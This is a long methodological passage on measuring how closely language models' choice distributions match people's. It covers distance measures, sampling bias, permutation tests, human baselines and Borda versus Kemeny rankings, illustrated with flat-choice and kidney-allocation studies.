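
### Why Model B comes closer than Model A

The table gives the share of choices that go to the cheaper flat in two tasks. The cheaper flat has the longer commute in the first task and the shorter commute in the second.

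| | Rent conflicts with commute | Cheaper flat is better on both | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.574 | 0.891 | |
| Model A | 0.646 | 0.985 | |
| Model B | 0.426 | 0.891 | |
| Distance of A from people | 0.071 | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| Distance of B from people | 0.149 | 0 | 0.074 |

Model B is closer on average, although Model A has the perfect rank correlation. When one flat is better on both rent and commute, the two effects add up to 2.1 in either order, so Model B's swap doesn't change its shares. Model A's doubled effects move its shares further from 50% in both tasks.

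Over all 31 tasks, the gap widens, with a mean distance of 0.102 for Model A and 0.056 for Model B. Yet Model A's more frequent choice matches that of the majority of people in every task, while Model B's differs in three. The result also depends on the mix of tasks. On the rent-commute conflict alone, Model A is closer to people than Model B is.

Model A's distance comes entirely from its scale, so sampling one-token answers at temperature 2 would remove it. No temperature would remove Model B's distance, because temperature never changes which option is more likely.

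### Models that always pick the majority option

If a model always picks the option that most people prefer, its total-variation distance from people equals the share of people who chose something else. That distance is 0.43 for the task in which rent and commute conflict, and 0.11 for the task in which one flat is better on both.

Other measures reward a model for always giving the most common answer. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026) describes a test that draws one answer from a model and one from a person and compares how typical each is of people's answers. A model that always gives the most common answer can never lose, because its answer is at least as typical as the person's.

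When people choose between two options and fewer than 75% pick the more popular one, a coin flip is closer to their choice distribution than always picking the more popular option. In the rent-commute conflict, the distance between a coin flip and people's choices is only 0.07. A small distance on a task where people split almost evenly may mean that the model chose at random, so it helps to also report the distance between people's choices and a uniform distribution, in which every option has the same share.

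Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, build this comparison into their score:

S = 100 × (1 − TVD(people, model) / TVD(people, uniform))

A score of 100 means a perfect match and 0 means no improvement on the uniform distribution. The ratio is undefined when people split evenly, so the researchers divide by the average for the whole dataset. They tested 45 models on 20 datasets of survey questions, economic choices and moral dilemmas. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero.

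They also compared 13 models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed and lowered it where they disagreed most. It stopped helping at a normalised entropy (a measure of disagreement from 0 to 1) of about 0.8. For two options, that is a split of roughly 76 to 24, close to the point at which always picking the majority option stops matching people's choices better than a coin flip does. This comparison is rough because many questions had more than two options, but it fits the researchers' explanation that tuning concentrates a model's answers on one option.

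### Sampling error

Two identical respondents almost never produce identical shares. If each splits evenly between two flats and the researcher samples each 30 times, their shares differ by about 0.10 on average. With 300 samples each, they differ by about 0.03. For a common share p and samples of size n and m, the average apparent distance is approximately

0.8 × √(p(1 − p)(1/n + 1/m))

The flat design has 200 people and 40 model samples for each task. Because of sampling error, a model that matched people perfectly would still show a distance of about 0.07 on an evenly split task and about 0.06 on average over all 31 tasks, slightly more than Model B's true distance of 0.056. This error grows with the number of options. With eight equally popular options and 30 samples each, two respondents with identical choice probabilities would differ by about 0.27.

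The estimate is biased upward because a distance cannot be negative. Positive and negative errors can cancel in a difference of means, but every error in the shares adds to a distance. Hung (2026), in *The Earth Moves, But So Does the Bias*, examines this bias for the Wasserstein distance, a related measure, and notes that it is common to simple estimates of distances.

Hung also warns that a bootstrap interval does not correct the inflated distance. The bootstrap resamples shares that already differ by chance, so it reproduces the inflated distance and estimates the variation around it. If two identical respondents happen to differ by 0.10, the resampled distances will centre on 0.10 or more, so an interval that excludes zero is not evidence of a real difference.

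A bootstrap interval can also be too narrow. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) sorted the behaviour of language models in a game into types, such as free riders, and compared the mix of types with a human one. Llama behaved as the same type in every condition, so every resample gave a distance of 0.5 and the interval ran from 0.5 to 0.5. This interval does not account for any uncertainty about the human figures, which came from a different game.

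### A permutation test

To find out whether an observed distance is larger than chance would produce, Hung recommends a permutation test. For one task in the flat design, it works as follows:

1. Calculate the observed distance between the 200 people and the 40 samples.
2. Put all 240 answers together, shuffle them, and divide them at random into groups of 200 and 40.
3. Calculate the distance between these two groups.
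4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say B = 2,000, and count how often the shuffled distance is at least as large as the observed one.
5. The p-value is (1 + that count) / (B + 1).

Suppose 115 of the 200 people and 28 of the 40 samples choose the cheap flat. The observed distance is 0.125, the shuffled distances average about 0.068, and the p-value is about 0.16, so chance could easily have produced this difference. The *excess distance* is the observed distance minus the shuffled average, which is 0.057 here. Hung uses it to describe the gap but doesn't present it as an unbiased estimate of the true distance.

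For a test over all 31 tasks, the researcher should keep each person's answers together when shuffling, as in the bootstrap for rank correlations. The researcher can group the model's answers into 40 sets, each with one answer per task, and treat each set as one person.

A large p-value does not prove that the distributions match. In one of Hung's simulations, each group had 1,000 profiles with six three-level attributes. One group chose the levels of every attribute equally often. When the other group chose the levels of all six attributes 27%, 33% and 40% of the time, the test detected the difference in every run. When only one attribute differed in this way, the test detected it in 35% of runs.

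### The human baseline

With enough data, a permutation test will detect differences too small to matter. A more useful standard is a *human baseline*, the distance between the choices of two groups of people on the same tasks.

The simplest way to obtain a standard for comparison is to split the human sample. Hung points out that the group sizes matter, because the bias depends on both. Two halves of 100 people each would differ by about 0.056 on an evenly split task, which is too strict a standard for a comparison of 200 people with 40 samples. Comparing 40 randomly chosen people with the other 160 gives about 0.071, close to the 0.069 expected for a perfect model. The researcher should repeat the split many times and average the results. A separately recruited second sample is better still, since it also captures differences between rounds of recruitment.

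*Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026) includes such a baseline in its score, 100 × (D_reference − D_model) / (D_reference − D_human). D_reference is the distance of an uninformed guess from people, and D_human is the expected distance between two resampled human datasets. A score of 100 means the model is as close to people as another sample of people would be. In SimBench, a score of 100 requires identical shares, which even a second sample of people would rarely achieve.

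In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) show how much a second human sample can change how a result is interpreted. They gave 47 generative language models the profiles of 100 Lithuanian employees and asked the models to answer 68 survey items as those employees would. They also tested 14 "decision models", which return a probability for each point on a rating scale instead of text. The overall score combined five components, including the distribution of answers to each item and the correlations between items.

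MiniMax M2.7 scored highest of the models against the 100 employees' real answers, at 0.84. Second samples of 100 real people, drawn from the same survey, averaged 0.79 over 20 draws, with a range from 0.76 to 0.84. Eight models beat that average, but the second human sample matched the employees' answer distributions more closely than any model did. It scored 0.99 on that component, which is one minus the average Jensen-Shannon divergence (described below), while no language model exceeded 0.90. Two of the other components varied so much between real samples that they made the overall score noisy.

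The same study shows that respondents can match the human distribution on each item without reproducing the correlations between items. The researchers created artificial respondents by drawing each answer independently from the human shares for that item. These respondents scored 0.99 on distributions and 0 on correlations between items. A distance calculated one task at a time cannot detect the missing correlations.

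### Observed, predicted and stated shares

The researcher can compare either the observed shares or the shares predicted by the fitted logit models. Predicted shares contain less noise because the fit uses all the tasks to estimate each share. In the flat design, five effects determine all 31 predicted shares, so using them would reduce the apparent distance of a perfect language model from about 0.06 to between 0.02 and 0.03, assuming independent answers and a correct logit model. If a balcony is worth more on a quiet street, both sets of predicted shares may be wrong, and the distance between them may miss a real disagreement.

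It therefore helps to calculate the distance between each respondent's observed and predicted shares first. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* makes a similar check on tasks left out of the fit, using mean squared error and correlation. Correlation alone would not be enough, because predictions that were 20 percentage points too high in every task would correlate perfectly with the observed shares despite a distance of 0.2.

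Separation also affects shares much less than it affects estimated effects. If a model chooses the cheap flat in all 40 samples, Firth's penalty gives an effect of 4.4, which corresponds to a share of 98.8%. The observed share is 100%, so using the penalised prediction instead changes the distance by little more than 0.01.

Some researchers instead ask a model to state what percentage of people would choose each option. Hu and colleagues did this for their instruction-tuned models because it gave better results than token probabilities. *BehaviorBench* (2026) compared this method with repeated sampling and found that most general-purpose models matched people's choices more closely when they stated percentages. Centaur-70B, a Llama model fine-tuned on psychology experiments, ranked second with samples and last with stated percentages. Stated percentages measure how well a model can describe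 people's choices. Behavioural alignment concerns the model's own choices, so measuring it requires samples or answer probabilities.

### Other distances

A five-point gap in an option's share counts the same in total-variation distance whether the option is common or rare. The *Hellinger distance*, which compares the square roots of the shares, gives more weight to rare options. With two options, shares of 50% and 55% for one of them have a Hellinger distance of 0.04, while shares of 0% and 5% have one of 0.16. The *Jensen-Shannon divergence* also gives rare options more weight. It is the information, in bits, that a single answer gives about which of the two distributions it came from, and it is about 0.002 for the first pair and 0.025 for the second. Either measure suits a study in which it matters whether a model ever makes a rare choice.

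The *Wasserstein distance* applies when some options are closer together than others. It multiplies the share of choices that would have to move by how far they would have to move. Suppose people split evenly between a low and a medium rent, one model splits evenly between low and high, and another splits evenly between medium and high. Half of each model's choices would have to change to match people's, so both models have a total-variation distance of 0.5. But that half would have to move one step for the first model and two steps for the second, so their Wasserstein distances are 0.5 and 1. When flats differ on several attributes, there is no single natural way to measure how far apart they are, so the researcher has to choose one.

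### Matching attributes without matching profiles

Hung and colleagues compared both marginal and joint distributions in their conjoint replications. A marginal distribution gives the share of chosen profiles that have each level of an attribute, such as the share of chosen immigrants who speak fluent English. The joint distribution gives the share of choices that went to each complete profile.

Two joint distributions can differ even when their marginal distributions match. Suppose half the flats that people choose are cheap with a long commute and half are expensive with a short one, while half the flats that a model chooses are cheap with a short commute and half are expensive with a long one. For both, 50% of the chosen flats are cheap and 50% have a short commute. But people and the model never choose the same kind of flat, so the total-variation distance between their joint distributions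 is 1. If the joint distributions match, the marginal ones must match too. The gap in the share of cheap flats, for example, can't exceed the distance between the joint distributions, because that distance is the largest gap in share for any set of profiles.

All five models met the standard for marginal distributions, but it was lenient. It required the average Hellinger distance to be reliably below 0.3. Suppose a two-level attribute varies at random, people ignore it, and a model always picks the profile with the better level when the two profiles differ. The better level then appears in 50% of the profiles people choose and 75% of those the model chooses, but the Hellinger distance is only 0.18. The standard also required a correlation of at least 0.7 between people's and the model's shares across all the levels. This is easy to meet when attributes have different numbers of levels, because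 each level of a two-level attribute will have a share near 50% and each level of a ten-level attribute a share near 10%, whoever is choosing.

The researchers compared the joint distributions using the Wasserstein distance, treating profiles as further apart the more attributes they differed on. Using a permutation test that kept each respondent's choices together, they found a significant difference in 121 of 165 runs (73%). Only five more runs looked different on the raw distance but not after correcting for sampling bias.

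The runs that passed are harder to interpret because, in 12 of the 13 set-ups, respondents chose most profiles only a few times, which makes differences hard to detect. In the study of candidates for office, nearly every chosen profile was unique, and all five models passed at a temperature of 0.5. The study of climate agreements had about 12 choices per chosen profile, and every model failed. Every model also failed in the immigration study, even though most profiles there were unique too.

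### Scenarios on which people disagree

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* uses tasks closer to the advice people ask chatbots for. The researchers turned statements from psychological questionnaires into 2,262 scenarios, each with two possible actions, such as confronting a friend or letting the matter go. For each scenario, ten people chose the action they thought was better, and each of the 25 models gave advice 20 times at temperature 1. Gemini 3 Flash classified each model answer as one action or the other. The study's "distributional gap" is the total-variation distance for two options.

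Even where people were most divided, a model's more common recommendation made up over 91% of its answers on average. Many models differed from people by nearly 50 points in these cases, which sampling error cannot explain. If people and a model were both equally likely to give either recommendation, the answers of ten people and 20 samples from the model would differ by only about 15 points on average.

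Using several models did not restore the variety. The researchers took one answer from each of ten models from different families, and the more common action still received at least 83% of the answers on average, no matter how divided people were. Models also rarely make the minority choice when they decide which patient should receive a kidney.

The researchers treat the gap as a diagnosis and do not claim that an assistant should vary its advice to match the population. It is easier to fault a model for departing from a clear consensus. In scenarios where people largely agreed, some frontier models recommended the opposite action 15–20% of the time.

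Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, found a smaller but similar gap in moral judgments. Their Moral Dilemma Dataset has 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they were in the wrong, and 51,776 judgments from other users. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the dilemmas so that models would be less likely to recognise them. They then asked each of ten models for as many judgments as people had given, about 32 per dilemma on average.

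The share of "acceptable" judgments differed from people's by an average of 0.25 for the best GPT models (GPT-4o-mini, o1 and o3-mini) and 0.28 for the Claude models. A "council" that drew its answers from all the models had the smallest difference, 0.22. On the most divisive dilemmas, the difference rose to about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.3 for the council. Two identical respondents with 32 judgments each would differ by about 0.10 by chance on an evenly split dilemma, so most of the gap is probably real. The gap on the most divisive dilemmas is smaller than the 0.4 to 0.5 expected from a model that always gave the majority judgment, but larger than that expected from a coin flip.

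The human judgments also have limits, since they came only from users who chose to reply, and those users may have read earlier replies before posting. Models prompted to answer as forum members of a given age and gender were no closer to people than the best models without such a prompt. But telling a model which moral values to consider, drawn from those people had mentioned on similar topics, improved alignment by 64%.

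## Ranking attributes by Borda score

Borda scores can combine separate rankings of the same attributes, such as one for each of nine models or each of 200 people. In each ranking of m attributes, the first attribute gets m − 1 points, the second gets m − 2, and so on down to 0 for the last. An attribute's Borda score is its total over all the rankings.

In the flat example, Model A's ranking gives 4 points to rent, 3 to the commute, 2 to quiet, 1 to light and 0 to a balcony. Model B's ranking swaps the first two. Rent and the commute therefore tie at 7 points across the two models, while people put rent first. This total should exclude the people's ranking, because adding it would give rent 11 points and the commute 10, which would hide the one difference between people and Model B.

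Dividing an attribute's total by the number of rankings and by m − 1 gives a score between 0 and 1, which is the average share of the other attributes that it outranks. For rent, the score is 7/(2 × 4) = 0.875. These scores can be compared between groups of different sizes. Tied attributes share the points for their places, so each gets half a point for every attribute it ties with. The points in each ranking therefore always add up to m(m − 1)/2, with or without ties.

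If the individual rankings have no ties, the Borda order is the one with the highest average Spearman's rho with them. An attribute's average Borda score is m minus its average rank, so sorting by score is the same as sorting by average rank, which minimises the sum of squared rank differences from the individual rankings.

The meaning of a Borda score depends on where the rankings come from. Respondents can rank the attributes directly, a researcher can rank each respondent's fitted effects, or the rankings can come from pairwise comparisons of complete options.

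### Rankings that respondents state

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran et al., 2025) studied whether chatbots' advice on health and money is safe for users in different circumstances. The researchers used rankings to choose which personal details to add to their test prompts. For each of eight themes, ten professionals ranked 14 details, such as income and debt, by relevance to safe advice. Another 100 people per theme ranked the same details by how likely they would be to mention them to a chatbot. The researchers combined each group's rankings by Borda count, so a detail that all ten professionals ranked first would score 130.

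The two groups' top fives shared an average of 4.5 details for the health themes and 3.75 for the financial ones. Two random sets of five out of 14 would share about 1.8, so the groups agreed a good deal about which details belong near the top. This measure ignores the order within the top five. It also doesn't measure agreement within each group, because a detail can get a middling Borda score when everyone ranks it in the middle or half rank it first and half last. A report of Borda scores should therefore include the spread of the ranks.

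Kempermann and colleagues caution that what people say they would disclose may differ from what they do disclose. Respondents who rank the attributes of flats directly must also imagine how much the rents and journeys differ, whereas a choice task specifies them.

### Rankings of fitted effects

The researcher can instead fit a choice model to each respondent's choices, rank the effects and give the ranks Borda points. Ranking removes differences in scale, as it does in a rank correlation. The table applies this method to the three models in the hotel study, using the monetary values inferred from their choices and the full range of 16 floors.

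| Attribute | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Club access | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Free cancellation | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Guest smartphone | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Harbour view | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Fuller minibar | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Higher floor | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The top two attributes are the same for all three models, but the lower four places in their combined order are much less certain. Gemini's values for the higher floor and the minibar were 171 and 165 Hong Kong dollars, and if these two swapped places in its ranking, the minibar would tie with the view in the combined order. People valued the view most and free cancellation least, and the rank correlation between their order and the models' combined order is −0.14.

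Borda scoring gives every ranking equal weight, which can be a drawback because an order estimated from a few noisy choices counts as much as a precise one. Recalculating the scores on bootstrap samples shows how much this matters. Closely related models are also a problem because three versions of one model count as three rankings, although they may share most of their training. If the attributes perfectly predict a respondent's choices (complete separation), there may be no finite effects to rank.

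Ranking each respondent's effects separately can give a different answer from fitting one model to everyone's pooled choices. Suppose three people choose a cheap flat with a long commute over an expensive one with a short commute 55% of the time, and two people choose it 5% of the time. Rent matters more to three of the five, so it gets more Borda points. But the cheap flat gets only 35% of the pooled choices, so a pooled fit puts the commute first. The results differ because the Borda score counts how many people put rent first, while the pooled fit also reflects how consistently they choose.

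### Contests between complete profiles

A researcher can also rank attributes from wins and losses, without fitting a choice model. Three attributes with two levels each give eight possible flats and 28 pairs. Suppose a respondent chooses by rent, considers the commute only if the rents are equal, and considers the street only if the rent and commute are both equal. The flats then win the following numbers of contests.

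| Rent | Commute | Street | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | short | quiet | 7 |
| low | short | noisy | 6 |
| low | long | quiet | 5 |
| low | long | noisy | 4 |
| high | short | quiet | 3 |
| high | short | noisy | 2 |
| high | long | quiet | 1 |
| high | long | noisy | 0 |

A flat's Borda score is the number of contests it wins in a complete round, and dividing by 7 gives its *win rate*. To compare attributes, the researcher averages the scores of the flats at each level of an attribute. Cheap flats win 5.5 contests on average and expensive ones 1.5, a gap of 4. The gap is 2 for the commute (4.5 against 2.5) and 1 for the street (4 against 3). As win rates, these gaps are 57, 29 and 14 percentage points, which are the average marginal component effects for this set of pairs.

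A logit fit would fail here because the choices are completely separated, but the gaps are still finite. This respondent would never accept a higher rent for any improvement in the commute, so a gap of 4 for rent against 2 for the commute does not mean that rent matters twice as much. The next table compares this strict respondent with three others. One makes the choices that the people's effects imply on average, another does the same with Model A's effects, and the third always picks the flat with the higher weighted sum under the people's effects.

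| Respondent | Rent | Commute | Street |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.95 | 1.44 | 0.95 |
| Model A | 2.79 | 2.02 | 1.32 |
| People's weights, no randomness | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Strictly rent, then commute, then street | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The order of the attributes is the same in every row, but the gaps between their scores grow as choices become more consistent, as raw logit effects do. The last two rows differ because of a single comparison, between a cheap flat with a long commute on a noisy street and an expensive flat with a short commute on a quiet street.

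### Why the logit fit usually gives the same order

If a design treats all the attributes alike, the fitted logit effects and the gaps in wins put the attributes in the same order. The reason is that the respondent's choices enter the log-likelihood only through the attribute totals. If βₖ is the effect of attribute k, and Tₖ is the number of times the respondent chose a flat with its better level, the log-likelihood is

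LL = Σₖ βₖTₖ − Σ ln Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ)

where the second sum runs over all the answers and depends only on the effects and the flats on offer.

1. Suppose respondents chose low rents more often than short commutes, so T is larger for rent, but the fit gives rent the smaller effect.
2. Swap the two effects. In a design that treats rent and the commute alike, the second sum does not change.
3. The first sum rises by the difference between the two effects multiplied by the difference between the two totals. The swapped effects therefore fit better, so the original ones cannot have been the maximum-likelihood estimates.

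The effects also can't be equal if the totals are unequal. Because the design is symmetric, equal effects would give equal expected totals, and at the maximum the expected totals match the observed ones. Each gap in wins is (2Tₖ − 28)/4, so the gaps have the same order as the totals. For the strict respondent, totals of 22, 18 and 16 give gaps of 4, 2 and 1.

The argument applies to the 28 pairs and to the 31 tasks of the flat design, which treat all five attributes alike. It also holds with a ridge penalty that is the same for every effect. The design therefore guarantees that the two orders agree, so their agreement is no extra evidence that either is right. If a balcony is worth more on a quiet street, both methods leave out this interaction in the same way.

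Win rates and logit effects can rank attributes differently when the design favours one attribute. In the earlier example with 200 people and three tasks, the gap in win rates was 26 points for rent and 10 for the commute. If 600 people instead of 200 answer the commute-only task and split in the same proportions, the gaps become 22 and 23 points, and the commute ranks above rent. The logit effects stay at about 1.2 for rent and 0.9 for the commute, because the fit accounts for which flats people could choose from. The rankings can also differ when attributes have different numbers of levels. In such designs, researchers should rank attributes by the fitted effects, not by raw win rates.

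### What pooling does to people who disagree

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved a related result about options. Their subject was the reward models that developers train on people's comparisons of chatbot answers. They call anything that affects a comparison but is missing from the data *hidden context*, such as the identity of the person who made it. They define the Borda count of option a as

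BC(a) = (1/m) Σ_b p(a, b)

where m is the number of options and p(a, b) is the probability that a random comparison favours a over b, with a tie counting as half a win. The theorem concerns a two-option logit that gives every option its own utility. If the researcher fits it to pooled comparisons, one option gets a higher utility than another exactly when its Borda count is higher.

The matching condition of the logit model explains why. At the best fit, each option's expected number of wins equals its observed number, apart from a small correction for the penalty. Expected wins rise with utility, so the option with more wins must have the higher utility. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs and a penalty on large utilities. It does not cover attribute effects. A conditional logit with five effects restricts the utilities of 32 flats, and its order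 of flats can differ from the Borda order. Attribute effects therefore need the separate argument about swapping two effects.

A pooled fit therefore ranks options by how often they win, which can differ from ranking them by their average value to people. In one experiment, Siththaranjan and colleagues gave each option a quality a between 0 and 1. Options below 0.8 were worth a to everyone, while the others were worth 2a to half the respondents and nothing to the rest. The learned utilities closely followed the Borda count. The option at a = 1 has a higher average value than the option at a = 0.79 (1 versus 0.79), but it wins only about 55% of its comparisons, compared with 89% for the other.

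Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone, even if the number of comparisons is unlimited. The order can be recovered if people's departures from the average follow the same well-behaved distribution for every option and are independent across options. Independence is a strong assumption for flats, since someone who dislikes noise will mark down every noisy flat.

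### Dependence on the list of attributes

The main weakness of Borda scores is that the order of two attributes can depend on a third. Suppose two respondents rank rent first, then the commute, then quiet, and three rank quiet first, then rent, then the commute. Rent comes first with 2 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 7 points, quiet gets 3 × 2 = 6 and the commute gets 2. If the researcher leaves out the commute, quiet beats rent by 3 points to 2, although every respondent still ranks rent and quiet in the same order as before. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, use the same numbers for a vote on colours.

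Rent has the higher score because two respondents rank the commute between rent and quiet, so each of them gives rent two points more than quiet instead of one. The wider gap may reflect a stronger preference, but it also depends on which attributes the researcher chose. If the study splits the commute into journey time, bus stops and parking, and all three take the commute's place in each ranking, rent's lead over quiet grows from 1 point to 5.

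Contests between complete flats give another result. If all five respondents decide strictly in their order of priorities, rent and quiet tie with summed gaps in wins of 14 each, and the commute has 7. Without the commute, quiet leads rent by 8 to 7. The same five people can therefore rank rent first, quiet first or the two equal, depending on the method and the list of attributes. To test the effect of the list, one can leave out each attribute in turn, recalculate the scores and report any attributes that change places.

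A *Condorcet winner* is an item that a majority prefers to each of the others in a head-to-head vote. In this example, quiet is the Condorcet winner because it beats both rent and the commute by 3 to 2. Dropping a losing attribute cannot change the winner. Other sets of votes can lack a Condorcet winner because majority preferences can form a cycle.

The *Kemeny* rule picks the complete order that conflicts with the fewest pairwise preferences. Of the 15 pairwise preferences of the five respondents, the order quiet, rent, commute conflicts with four and the Borda order of rent, quiet, commute conflicts with five, so the Kemeny rule puts quiet first. The Kemeny order has the highest average Kendall's tau with the individual rankings, and the Borda order has the highest average Spearman's rho, so the two rules can disagree for the same reason that tau and rho can. Here, the Kemeny order has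 an average tau of 0.47 and an average rho of 0.4, and the Borda order has an average tau of 0.33 and an average rho of 0.5.

A computer can quickly apply the Kemeny rule to five attributes by checking all 120 orders, but 14 attributes have about 87 billion orders and require a more efficient method. Borda scores are quick to calculate for any number of attributes and show how close two attributes are. Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out that, by Arrow's impossibility theorem, every voting rule lacks some desirable property. For a short list of attributes, reporting both the Borda and Kemeny orders takes little extra work.

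### Who should get the kidney

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) applies win rates to decisions in which respondents read about two patients who need a transplant and choose who should receive the only available kidney. The human choices came from earlier studies. The models include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, and several versions of Gemini. By default, the models answered at temperature 1 with their earlier answers still in the conversation.

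One experiment had 14 scenarios, which each model answered 60 times. The patients differed in age, daily drinks and number of dependants. Nine scenarios varied one attribute and five varied several. When only age or only drinking varied, the models largely agreed with the majority of people and favoured the younger patient and the lighter drinker. They differed more on dependants. When one patient had one dependant and the other had two, GPT-4o always chose the patient with two, while Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the patient with one in 82% of its answers if both patients were drinkers and 92% if neither was.

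The other experiment used eight patient profiles, one for each combination of age (30 or 70), drinking habit (one drink a month or five a day) and health (either no other major problems or skin cancer in remission). A sample of 289 people judged all 28 pairs, and each model judged them 30 times. The researchers randomised the order of the pairs and swapped the two patients in half of them.

People tended to give age more weight than drinking, preferring a young heavy drinker to an old light drinker in the same health. The table gives the gap for each attribute in percentage points, calculated from the rounded win rates that Dickerson and colleagues report for the profiles.

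| Model | Age | Drinking | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.3 | 52.3 | 11.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.8 | 48.8 | 21.8 |
| GPT-4o | 30.5 | 45.0 | 26.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 36.5 | 42.5 | 13.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 40.0 | 41.5 | 16.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.3 | 40.8 | 16.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 44.0 | 40.0 | 15.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53.0 | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.5 | 31.5 | 15.0 |

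Five of the nine models put drinking first, the reverse of people's order. A respondent who decided by one attribute and used each later one only to break ties would have gaps of 57.1, 28.6 and 14.3. Both DeepSeek models came close to this pattern with age first, and Llama did with drinking first. People were less strict, sometimes choosing the older patient when the younger one both drank heavily and had had cancer.

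Across the nine rankings, drinking has 14 Borda points, age has 13 and health has 0. Drinking's lead depends on Gemma, whose gaps for drinking and age differ by only 1.5 points. If Gemma ranked them in the opposite order, age would lead 14 to 13. "Models put drinking before age" is therefore a poor summary of this group.

The order of whole profiles hides most of the disagreement between models and people. All nine models agree with people on the best two and the worst two of the eight profiles. Dickerson and colleagues describe Gemini 1.5 Pro as matching people's priorities. If Gemini also orders the profiles as people do, Spearman's rho between people and GPT-4o is 0.95, and even for Llama it is 0.88. These high correlations give little evidence of shared priorities, because it is obvious which profiles belong at the top and bottom.

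The researchers also ranked the profiles by Kemeny order, which is identical to the win-rate order for most models. The young, healthy light drinker was the Condorcet winner for every model. Claude's Kemeny order puts every light drinker above every heavy drinker, but its win-rate order does not. Gemma's win-rate order puts the old light drinker above the young heavy drinker, and its Kemeny order reverses them. (The paper's text describes Gemma's difference the wrong way round, but the lists of profiles are clear.) The choice of method therefore changes the result mainly where age and drinking matter almost equally.

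### How stable the kidney results are

Removing the conversation history had a larger effect. Without it, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku strictly put age before drinking, the opposite of their order in the table. Llama and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose whichever patient came first when a young heavy drinker met an old light drinker in the same health. Dickerson and colleagues conclude that none of these changes brought the models closer to people, but GPT-4o and Claude did move towards the human order of age and drinking. The table shows these two models' order when the conversation included their earlier answers, so it may not describe how they would decide a single case.

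Temperature had little effect on most models' profile orders, but Gemini 1.5 Pro was an exception. At temperature 0, drinking moved narrowly ahead of age, and at temperature 2, all its win rates were between 46% and 53%, close to random choice. In two of the 14 scenarios, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama each chose one patient every time at temperature 1 and the other every time at temperatures 0 and 2. Temperature alone should not reverse a choice, so something else probably differed between these runs.

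The earlier version of the study covers eight models, and the later one adds Gemini 2.5 Pro and an experiment with more controversial attributes, such as past crimes. According to the earlier version, every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro put drinking before age. This contradicts the same version's description of the two DeepSeek models as consistently favouring the younger patient.

### Minority choices and indecision

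Win rates measure a group's priorities but not whether its members disagree. In the 14 scenarios, 17.31% of people's answers went against the majority. For models, the share of answers that went against the model's own majority ranged from 0.24% for Llama to 6.31% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o's reported figure is 2.98%, although its answers by scenario imply only about 0.1%. The gap between people and models is large either way, but it compares a population with a single respondent, so it does not mean that the average person is less decisive than a model.

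Dickerson and colleagues tested indecision directly by adding the option to flip a coin. People used it across most scenarios. The models seldom did, and even Claude 3.5 Haiku, which used it most, did so much less often than people. Four other wordings, including "Both patients deserve the kidney" and "I need more information", made little difference overall, though they changed how often Claude and Gemini 2.0 Flash declined to choose. At temperature 2, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 flipped the coin almost every time, but they also produced a lot of gibberish, so their coin flips are little evidence of careful doubt.

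A Borda score can include coin-flip answers by counting each as half a win for each patient. Two patients then get the same score whether every respondent flips a coin or half choose each patient, so the share of coin flips has to be reported separately.

The researchers also tried to teach four open models the human pattern by fine-tuning them on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, then tested them on further decisions by the same people. Qwen 3 14B improved most, from 58% to 77% correct, which is about as accurate as a simple decision tree trained on the same data. When the training data included coin flips for undecided cases, the models began to flip coins too, but over 60% of their flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had been undecided.

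Examples in the prompt did not help much either. Adding 20 of a person's earlier decisions lowered GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting the next 20 from 61% to 57%, and raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 58% to 64%. A decision tree fitted to the same 20 examples reached 77%, so the examples evidently contained information about each person's priorities that the language models made little use of.

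## Checking whether one ranking describes the choices

A discrete choice model produces a ranking even when no single ranking describes the choices. If a respondent flips a coin in all 31 tasks of the flat design, the model still fits five effects, which can be put in order. The same is true of a group made up of two camps with opposite priorities. Borda scores share this weakness, and they also depend on the list of attributes. Before reporting a ranking, a researcher can look for cycles in the choices, test whether the choices mix several rankings, and compare the inferred ranking with the one the respondent states.

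### Counting cycles

Preferences are *transitive* if preferring x to y and y to z means also preferring x to z. Three options that break this rule form a *circular triad*. For example, someone might choose low rent over a short commute, a short commute over a quiet street, and a quiet street over low rent. No ranking fits all three choices, but a logit model would still rank the attributes.

The flat design already contains the tasks for this check. Fifteen of its tasks compare every pair of six flats, which are the worst possible flat and the five flats that improve on it in a single attribute. Six flats make 20 sets of three. In a set without a cycle, exactly one flat beats both of the others, while in a circular triad none does. A flat that wins s contests beats both others in s(s − 1)/2 sets, so the number of circular triads among n options is

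T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2

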